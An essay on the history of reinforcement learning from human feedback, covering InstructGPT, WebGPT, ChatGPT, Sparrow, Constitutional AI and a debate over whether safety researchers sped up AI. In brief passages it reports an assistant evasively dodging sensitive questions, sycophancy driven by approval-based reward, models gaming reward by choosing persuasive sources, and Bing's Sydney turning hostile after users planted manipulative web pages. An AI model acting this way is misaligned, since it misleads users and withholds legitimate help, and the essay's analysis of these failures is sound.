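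In the last term, x is a passage of ordinary pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. The term rewards the model for still predicting such text well, which limits how much it forgets as it learns to score higher on the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues tested models trained with and without this term, and usually call the ones trained with it InstructGPT.

### Who judged InstructGPT, and on what

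OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the example answers, rank the outputs and do the main evaluations. It selected them partly for their ability to recognise harmful outputs. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' finished products. Almost half the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a short story, and another 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% were in English. The contractors could see a prompt but sometimes had to guess what the customer wanted it for.

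For the evaluation, the contractors compared how the models answered prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion weights, the same number as the largest GPT-3 model.

| 175-billion InstructGPT compared with a 175-billion model | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with example answers in the prompt | 71% |
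| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached, which other researchers had already used to train models to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues argued that these collections worked less well here because they contained many classification and short-answer questions, which are easy to mark automatically but made up only about 18% of customers' prompts.

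The prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because people had written most of them for an earlier version of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3 models, and the results did not change much. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

The paper's best-known result is that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later writers disagree on which 175-billion model lost. *What just happened?* quotes the result and adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, citing the paper's opening chart. The chart shows how often each model's answers beat those of the supervised 175-billion model, which Ouyang and colleagues used as a baseline because its performance was near the middle of the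 range. But the abstract and the chart's caption both say that the small model beat plain GPT-3, and the paper reports that it also won when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt. The paper does not claim that the small model beat the supervised one.

The difference matters because the essay uses the result to argue against Christiano's view that supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well for ChatGPT. Outperforming plain GPT-3 cannot settle that, since supervised fine-tuning also improved greatly on plain GPT-3. The 73% in the table is better evidence because it compares models of equal size with and without the later stages. It is still not a fair test of RLHF against imitation, because the RLHF model benefited from the contractors' rankings as well as their example answers.

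### What got worse

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and a French-to-English translation test. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance from making a model behave as intended. They worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use more capable models without the safety training.

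Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced the drops in test scores. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it remained behind on the other three tests. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests.

The results on harm were also mixed. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no better, and when asked to be toxic it was much worse. It showed no improvement on tests for social bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They had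 asked contractors to put helpfulness first during training and left the harder question of when to refuse for later work.

InstructGPT therefore advanced alignment mostly in the sense that it did what users asked. Doing what users ask also makes a model commercially useful, so it is hard to call the gain in usefulness a side effect. But Ouyang and colleagues also had a longer-term purpose. They described RLHF as a building block for proposals to align systems more capable than people, and argued that testing it on real customers would show which alignment techniques worked.

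### WebGPT and ChatGPT

Meanwhile, some of the same researchers had taught GPT-3 to look things up. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting work on factual mistakes in language models. The motives for this project were also mixed. The paper begins by suggesting that systems that answer questions at length could become one of the main ways people learn about the world.

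WebGPT used a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a description of the current page and issued a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link or scrolling down. It could also save passages to cite, and when it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from them. The researchers asked for citations so that contractors could judge whether the sources supported an answer without having to research the subject themselves. They recognised that this also encouraged a model to pick whichever sources contractors would find convincing, and suggested debate as a possible remedy.

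The model first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, most of which were used to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

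Schulman, one of WebGPT's leaders, later led the creation of ChatGPT. He described the connection between the two projects to Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. People who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the team decided that the next version of WebGPT should hold a conversation. The team built this version on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, and put less emphasis on browsing because the model already contained so much knowledge. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still the instruction-following models, and the team eventually combined those models' training data with its own conversations.

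Schulman thought the conversational format helped in itself. Contractors found it hard to say what counted as completing a text helpfully. They had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so their judgements gave the model a more coherent personality.

*What just happened?* goes further and reports that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. It quotes an unnamed researcher who was around the team and called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman, who worked on both systems, gives an account that supports the claim that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, but the claim about shared code rests on the essay. The essay also recalls Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment work, because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and says that this attracted several researchers who cared about alignment.

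### Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow

Before ChatGPT, two other companies built assistants with human feedback, both with the involvement of people from OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating both the reward model and the assistant about once a week with new human judgements, a slower version of the continuous feedback used in 2017.

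Bai and colleagues also found that the reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so a model had to drift about four times as far to double its gain in reward. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they reported that the training improved performance on almost all their language tests and was compatible with specialised skills such as Python programming. The two companies used different models, feedback and tests, so their results do not necessarily conflict. The results do show that an alignment tax is not inevitable.

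The essay is particularly critical of Anthropic's early work. General-purpose assistants barely existed when Anthropic proposed to study how to make one helpful, honest and harmless, so the company had to build the assistant it wanted to make safe. The essay does credit Anthropic for not releasing its assistant, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

At DeepMind, Irving and Jack Rae started work in 2020 on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving then led the development of an assistant called Sparrow, which *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes. Like WebGPT, Sparrow could search the web. It wrote a query, received an extract from the results of a Google search and used that extract to answer. The interface could show the extract to the user as supporting evidence.

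According to *What just happened?*, Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, without giving a source. Hassabis admitted he had expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning "seemed too easy", and concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The conclusion is striking because he had bet on other approaches, and DeepMind's leaders had long thought that agents would need to learn in simulated worlds. But he reached it after chatbots had succeeded, and his company had used only the RLHF route.

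Irving took the method from OpenAI to DeepMind, whose safety team had also helped to invent it, and Amodei and others took it to Anthropic. The two labs' success with it is therefore good evidence of how the idea spread, but weak evidence that anyone else would have arrived at it independently.

### New ability or better use of existing ability

Most of the evidence from these years suggests that human feedback helped people use abilities the models already had. OpenAI noted that InstructGPT's training used very little compute compared with pretraining. Several test scores also fell, which would be surprising if the training had made the model more capable overall.

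InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. Those few examples probably did not teach the model French or programming. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompts. In one example, the researchers asked both models what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 responded with multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. But over repeated attempts, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time.

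When WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest, people preferred the result 68% of the time to a single answer from the same imitation-trained model. The reward model could only choose among answers this model had already written, so the whole gain came from selecting its better attempts. After reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, the model's answers were preferred to the imitation-trained model's only 58% of the time. Browsing was a new ability, since GPT-3 did not know the browser's commands, but the model learned it from human demonstrations.

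OpenAI's researchers said much the same about ChatGPT. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Schulman said ChatGPT did not differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. Leike added that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

Bai and colleagues found that nearly all their test scores rose, which is the main evidence that human feedback gives models new skills. But scores can also rise because a model has become better at doing what the question asks, so the finding does not show that the model learned new skills.

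It is less clear how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning. In a comment on his own essay, Christiano judged the difference between the supervised and RLHF versions of GPT-3.5 to be real but modest. Schulman told Patel that an outside developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but probably not by training once on answers written by people. A model may be unable to reproduce such answers well, however good they are. The developer would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's outputs and then training it on the corrected versions. Schulman said this process "looks a bit more like RL" and thought it would have taken real work.

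### Preference training after ChatGPT

Developers continued to use human preferences to train and evaluate commercial models. By May 2024, the current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the version OpenAI had first released, on a scale computed from people's choices between models' answers. At that gap, people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including better data and repeated rounds of feedback. Developers have also used AI models for some of the judging.

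When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also used preferences to train a router that decided which of ChatGPT's several models should handle each request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router trained continuously on how often users preferred its responses, when they switched to another model, and how often the answers were correct. ChatGPT's ordinary users supplied these judgements, most of them probably without knowing it. OpenAI also reported that it had reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is a natural risk when a model's reward depends on people's approval.

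## How much this work sped up AI

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people who feared advanced AI thought he had helped bring it closer, because human feedback had turned language models into products that were drawing money into the field. Christiano thought the effect was small. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but he admitted they were wild guesses.

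Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted this, replied that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he gave RLHF most of the credit. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that safety researchers had also helped build the large language models themselves, for reasons that don't hold up well.

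### Why Christiano expected a small effect

Christiano wrote in early 2023 that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and developers could fix the more obvious problems with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought somebody would almost certainly have developed it by then anyway. An idea speeds up a field only while it is useful and nobody else would have developed it yet, and he thought this period had been short for RLHF.

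He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contributions to AI progress should be a small part of the total, unless the details of a particular case show otherwise. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, and each extra person adds less when many are already at work. This is a sensible starting point, but it carries less weight for RLHF, which people single out because it looks like an exception.

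One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work can't have done much for safety either. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner. Safety and capabilities get the same head start, but it may help one more than the other. He and his colleagues developed RLHF before it was commercially important, so in his view the early years did little harm, and they gave researchers time to start on harder methods that build on it, such as debate.

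He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that most of the follow-up methods did not work well with models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have worked on approaches suited to small models while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. This reduces the benefit of his work to safety, but doesn't change his estimate of how much he accelerated AI.

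### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Christiano at first called Habryka's $10 billion figure unreasonable because ChatGPT was only one of many influences on AI investment, along with GPT-3, the transformer and Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI. He argued that crediting each of them on that scale would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain.

In response, Habryka guessed that the world was investing $200–500 billion a year in AI, including start-ups and the internal spending of companies such as Google. He thought this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT accounted for half of the difference, or $50–125 billion. Ten billion would be 8–20% of that, which he thought was a fair share for ChatGPT as by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

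Part of the disagreement disappeared once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of $200–500 billion, and Christiano said he was "probably happy to agree" to an increase of that size. He also conceded that many different things could each have moved investment by $10 billion. The variances of independent influences add, so 100 influences of $10 billion each produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

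Christiano then guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He gave no working, but the one-year figure can be roughly checked. If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more in a single year would add 7–18 days of progress. But spending has diminishing returns, and if the extra money is only a third as productive as the average dollar, the gain is 2–6 days, which matches his estimate of less than a week.

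A lasting increase is worth more. Suppose AI reaches a given level of ability when yearly investment reaches a given amount. If investment grows by a fraction g each year, then raising it permanently by a fraction s brings that date forward by

ln(1 + s) / ln(1 + g) years.

If investment doubles every year, an increase of 2–5% moves the field ahead by about 1.5 to 3.7 weeks. If investment grows by 30% a year, the same increase moves it ahead by about 4 to 10 weeks, because the field would otherwise have taken longer to reach that level. Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks is therefore consistent with very fast growth, or with an increase that partly fades. He said that the answer depended on how fast investment was growing.

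Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI more than ordinary AI investment, much of which goes into applications. He therefore multiplied its effect by three to five, raising it from one or two weeks to three to ten. He then allowed for a smaller chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and arrived at 8–16 weeks. Christiano estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka remarked that the two estimates were not enormously far apart, and he worried at least as much about the number of companies that had joined the race.

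Nearly every input is a guess. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated, because four large companies investing $50 billion each would each need about 55,000 people working on AI, a large part of their workforces, even at $300,000 per person plus twice that in equipment. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all of them together. If the total were smaller, the same $10 billion would be a larger share of it. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

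These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF's contribution depends on how much of ChatGPT's success it caused. Habryka said at least half, which would make RLHF's contribution four to eight weeks or more. If RLHF caused a tenth of the success, and Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT were right, its contribution would be less than three days.

### What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Habryka first claimed of ChatGPT that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF". That was too strong, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the newer GPT-3.5, and Christiano pointed to significant improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because it was a conversational assistant, anyone could easily use it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have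 had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress at the latest when GPT-4 was released, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

The best available comparison was between two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI offered to developers: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Text-davinci-003 appeared only days before ChatGPT, but developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 for months without any comparable excitement. Christiano thought the difference between the two was real but modest, based on side-by-side comparisons. A commenter who used the models most days had noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive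 results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because people's ratings had shaped both models. Commenters reported that, according to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated most highly. Some argued that this is a form of reinforcement learning, at least when a developer repeats the cycle of generating, rating and imitating outputs. Others objected that it only teaches a model to repeat what has already worked. The modest difference between the two models suggests that the reward model and reinforcement learning added little to ordinary performance, but it is not evidence about a chatbot trained without any human ratings. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

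Ngo relied on another comparison, the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that this figure was probably inflated, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the same kind of people who then judged it. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but when a commenter pressed him, he accepted that it could bring the number "a long way down". Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, but they still worked for OpenAI on the same task.

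In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was sometimes hostile to its users. Habryka treated it as a natural experiment. As he understood it, Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and the result was not economically viable. If he was right, RLHF was what made such a chatbot viable as a product.

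A commenter in the thread blamed poor training instead. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though Google had also trained LaMDA without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to manipulate it. Habryka accepted that bad data might be the cause, but offered to bet that with only more supervised training, Microsoft would still see much worse failures than ChatGPT's. The claim that Sydney had no RLHF was a guess by the writer Gwern, though by 2026 Ngo was stating it as fact.

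Another commenter suggested that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. This fits the evidence better than either of the original positions. Ordinary use of the text-davinci models would show only a modest difference, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people cares a great deal about its worst answers. If so, Christiano was roughly right about RLHF's effect on ability but too dismissive of its effect on products. OpenAI could test this by training GPT-3.5 only on good dialogues and letting strangers try to make it give bad answers.

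### Who else would have done it

Habryka pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind's Sparrow is a possible exception, though Irving led that work after leaving OpenAI.

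Christiano's explanation was that RLHF had not yet been worth much commercially, and that others would have developed it once it was. Habryka recalled, while warning that he might be misremembering, that people including Christiano had made a version of this argument before ChatGPT. They said that if RLHF were holding back commercial products, people who wanted to build such products would already be working on it. If his memory is right, ChatGPT is some evidence against that reasoning, because RLHF was valuable and had been public for years, yet few companies had taken it up.

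Christiano thought John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

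Schulman's record supports Christiano's view that Schulman would have trained language models with human feedback anyway. He had pioneered the training algorithm PPO two years before OpenAI published its first results with human feedback on language models. But his record doesn't show how soon he would have done it. By the time he built ChatGPT, his colleagues had spent years learning how to train reward models and instruct contractors. Without them, he would have had to do some of that work himself.

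More generally, Christiano said he tends to think that fundamentals drive technology, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular people and chance. This disagreement affects how much evidence each of them needs before crediting one project with a large change, and no fact about ChatGPT will settle it.

### The argument against delay

Even if RLHF did speed up AI, Christiano doubted that holding it back would have helped much. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less in them. This would have created an *overhang*, meaning unused potential for progress that people can later realise abruptly. Once people noticed their mistake, they would have invested heavily, and progress would have been faster than if that investment had started earlier. He thought it much better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost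 $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to rise suddenly.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the dangerous stretch of AI development covers a hundredfold increase in effective computing, which counts both better algorithms and more chips. Suppose also that better chips and algorithms triple effective computing every year. If developers are already spending as much as they can when they enter this stretch, they take 4.2 years to cross it. If they have been spending a tenth of that and catch up during the first year, effective computing grows thirtyfold in that year and the whole crossing takes 2.1 years. They enter the stretch later but have half as long to study nearly dangerous systems, and Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen in that period. He thought such effects would cancel "most of the benefits" of slowing down, which implies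 that delay would still have had some benefit.

Ngo objects that people who wanted to speed up one part of AI could always assume that another part would hold progress back later. Safety researchers used overhangs to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, and if all of these speed up, little is left to slow progress. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang in computing, but Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Ngo also argues that early progress draws in more hardware instead of using up a fixed supply, citing an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

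Several commenters thought he had misread the argument, which is about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level of ability. Earlier work can bring that level forward and still make progress after it slower. They gave the same answer to Ngo's point about a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. Such a loop would still run more slowly on fewer chips. One of them conceded that impressive demonstrations could attract more hardware investment, which could undermine the argument. Another replied that AI now seems likely to start improving itself just as spending on hardware is growing fastest, so the attempt to use up the overhang came at about the worst possible time.

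In the example above, the early developers have already reached their spending limit when they enter the dangerous stretch. If their success persuades investors to raise the limit, the surge still happens, and sooner. That looks closer to what has happened since 2022. A commenter who once found the overhang argument extremely convincing now doubts that delaying language models by four years would have made later progress much faster. Christiano himself now takes the possibility of an abrupt acceleration seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he called the evidence very uncertain, but wrote that automated AI research might rapidly accelerate itself. If it did, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. The logic of the overhang argument still holds, but it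 is far from certain that earlier progress will make later progress more gradual.

### Safety reasons for larger language models

During the exchange with Habryka, Christiano said that the big argument for harm came from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", rather than from RLHF. This is the main subject of *What just happened?*

At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. He wanted stronger models for research on human feedback. He also told Hao that nobody knew what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like, so OpenAI should practise on systems that shared some of its opportunities and difficulties. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Amodei, Irving and Christiano were the people who favoured aggressive scaling,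 but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Early experiments had shown that research on human feedback needed stronger models. But the research may still not have justified speeding up AI, and nobody seems to have worked out publicly how much acceleration it was worth. The safety researchers also didn't start the approach behind these models. Google researchers invented the transformer, and GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who were interested in it apart from any safety argument.

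Safety researchers may have changed DeepMind's direction. The company's leaders were interested in simulated worlds, and one team was building a huge one called Gaia, where agents would evolve by hunting and eating one another. Hassabis believed that language was of limited value without experience of the physical world. When Irving arrived from OpenAI, he argued that a model could learn a great deal from text because people had already put their experience of the world into words. According to Mallaby, his arrival "tipped the balance" towards large language models, and Gopher followed. But GPT-3 came out in the same year that work on Gopher began, and would have given DeepMind a strong reason to build a large language model even without Irving.

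Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo suspects they were insincere, because they then added reinforcement learning to language models. That doesn't follow, because a person could fear an agent that learns all its goals from reward and still accept a small amount of reinforcement learning on a model that has mostly learned from human writing.

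Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave a different reason. It said that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Alignment researchers used to have one, it argued, because no general and capable AI system existed for them to study, but large language models had removed that excuse. Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. The stated reason may well have been sincere, but the research still produced an assistant.

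Ngo retracted one of his accusations against Amodei, which concerned a 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper came from a team Amodei led, with Jared Kaplan as first author. It showed that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its size, data and computing power grow, which let developers forecast what a larger model would gain. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible, and he had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back even work that accelerated AI so directly. He had inferred this attitude from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, though he remained puzzled that a paper could come out against the team leader's wishes and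 did not change his view of its influence.

### When everyone expects someone else to do it

Ngo's best argument is against the claim that "someone else will do it anyway". OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built chatbots with human feedback in 2022, and safety researchers were deeply involved in all three projects. When people on one project expected someone else to go ahead without them, that person was often another safety researcher who expected the same.

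Suppose three laboratories will each have a chatbot ready within a few months of each other. If one holds back, the public still gets a chatbot from the other two, so each laboratory can correctly say that its own decision hardly matters. But if all three hold back and the next group needs two years, their joint effect is a two-year delay. Individual effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave the example of two founders who could not have started a company without each other. The usual counterfactual test credits each founder with the whole company, so adding their effects counts the company twice.

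Christiano's estimate of a few days could therefore be right even if safety researchers as a group had a large effect. One of Ngo's critics in the comments thought the group had brought AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most. That upper limit is far larger than any figure Christiano and Habryka discussed, but it covers the whole community's work, and the commenter gave no calculation for it.

Ngo concludes that people should make such choices as if they were choosing for a much wider group. This is a disagreement about how to reason, because two people could accept the same history and still differ on which group to count. As another commenter pointed out, his rule has a practical limit, because Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many universities would have carried on without the safety researchers and would have had fewer people who took the risks seriously.

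### What the work gave in return

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change his own work if those choices had made things worse. But he said Ngo had described the downsides at length and seemed to assume that the benefits were close to zero.

Marks defended starting with RLHF as ordinary good science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate had helped or the model had simply learned from people's judgements. They needed results from RLHF alone for comparison. This is a good reason to study RLHF before debate, although the comparison doesn't require turning RLHF into a product.

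Marks also listed ways the present could be worse. AI systems could be causing much more havoc. They could reason without leaving any readable text, or be useless for tasks that no automatic test can grade, including many in safety research. He thought earlier safety work had probably helped avoid these problems, partly by favouring language models. He agreed with Ngo that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. He acknowledged at the start that his job gives him a stake in the answer.

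Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of them down to luck. He didn't think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and said he wasn't confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world. He was more confident about a problem in people's thinking, a tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, which he called "pessimization". He thought that people who show this tendency should not have great power.

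Commenters disagreed about whether "pessimize" is a fair word. One argued that pessimizing a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if you had done nothing, and that alignment would probably be in a worse state today if the safety community had never existed. Another granted this but compared the community's record with what it could easily have done instead. This commenter argued that if its members had all refused to work on capabilities, alignment research might have been further ahead by the time AI became as capable as it is today. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about the word, because they were comparing what happened with different alternatives.

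Neither Christiano nor Irving answered Ngo at comparable length. Christiano's September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board discusses current dangers and does not revisit RLHF. Ngo quotes Irving's explanation of his earlier move from industry to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Irving wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks were correct in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

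There is also some evidence of how the work looked at the time. A commenter who had been at OpenAI remembers arguing that WebGPT's safety rationale was obviously weak. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, had praised the 2020 paper on summarization. He said he was pleased the researchers had realised that "this breaks down if you load it too much" and had then measured how much. He was praising the experiment on training too hard against a reward model, which is narrower than endorsing RLHF. Ngo still found the praise surprising, and said it moved him somewhat away from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably and towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet.

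Ngo nevertheless wants safety researchers to treat any argument that relies on hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. One of his critics replied that such reasoning is difficult and often biased, but that a community that refused to consider it would rule out too much useful work. Ngo's rule may help people decide whom to trust, but anyone who wants to know whether RLHF was worth developing still has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

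## Feedback from AI models and on single reasoning steps

At the end of 2022, two groups published early attempts to get more out of the expensive human judgements used in RLHF. Anthropic had an AI model do part of the judging, and DeepMind graded the individual steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

Feedback from AI models and feedback on single reasoning steps both seem to have contributed to today's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Published work confirms some of these connections, but DeepSeek, which has published the most detailed account of how a developer built such a model, reports that it tried step-by-step grading and gave it up.

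### Written principles instead of human labels

Constitutional AI uses a short list of written principles, in place of human labels, to train a model to avoid harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) said they wanted to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, since some would match or exceed human ability. They also wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which dodged sensitive questions because the people rating it had rewarded dodging. A list of principles is also easier to inspect and quicker to change than a large set of private labels.

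The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers ask the assistant what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask for a rewrite, and it advises the user not to do it. The assistant revises each answer four times, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers did this for about 183,000 prompts, more than three-quarters of them written by a model. They then trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

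Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and asking it to revise its answers without critiquing them first worked about as well.

The next stage works like RLHF, except that an AI model compares the answers for harmlessness. The newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" then answers a multiple-choice question, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI-labelled comparisons and 135,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer.

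Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose between two answers. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and training on these labels pushed the assistant towards extreme responses. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula that RLHF has used since 2017, a reward model that matches a 99% preference must score the two answers ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, apart. The limit reduces the largest gap to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

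Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. It lost little helpfulness and almost never dodged a question. However, the comparison gave the new method an advantage, because Anthropic told the workers in this test to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The human labels used to train the other model were collected earlier, when Anthropic had simply asked for the more harmless answer, which encouraged evasion. The test therefore compared two sets of instructions as well as human and AI feedback.

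Training too hard against a reward model was still a danger with AI feedback. Overtrained models scolded users, or ended replies to offensive questions by assuring the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI judges at DeepSeek

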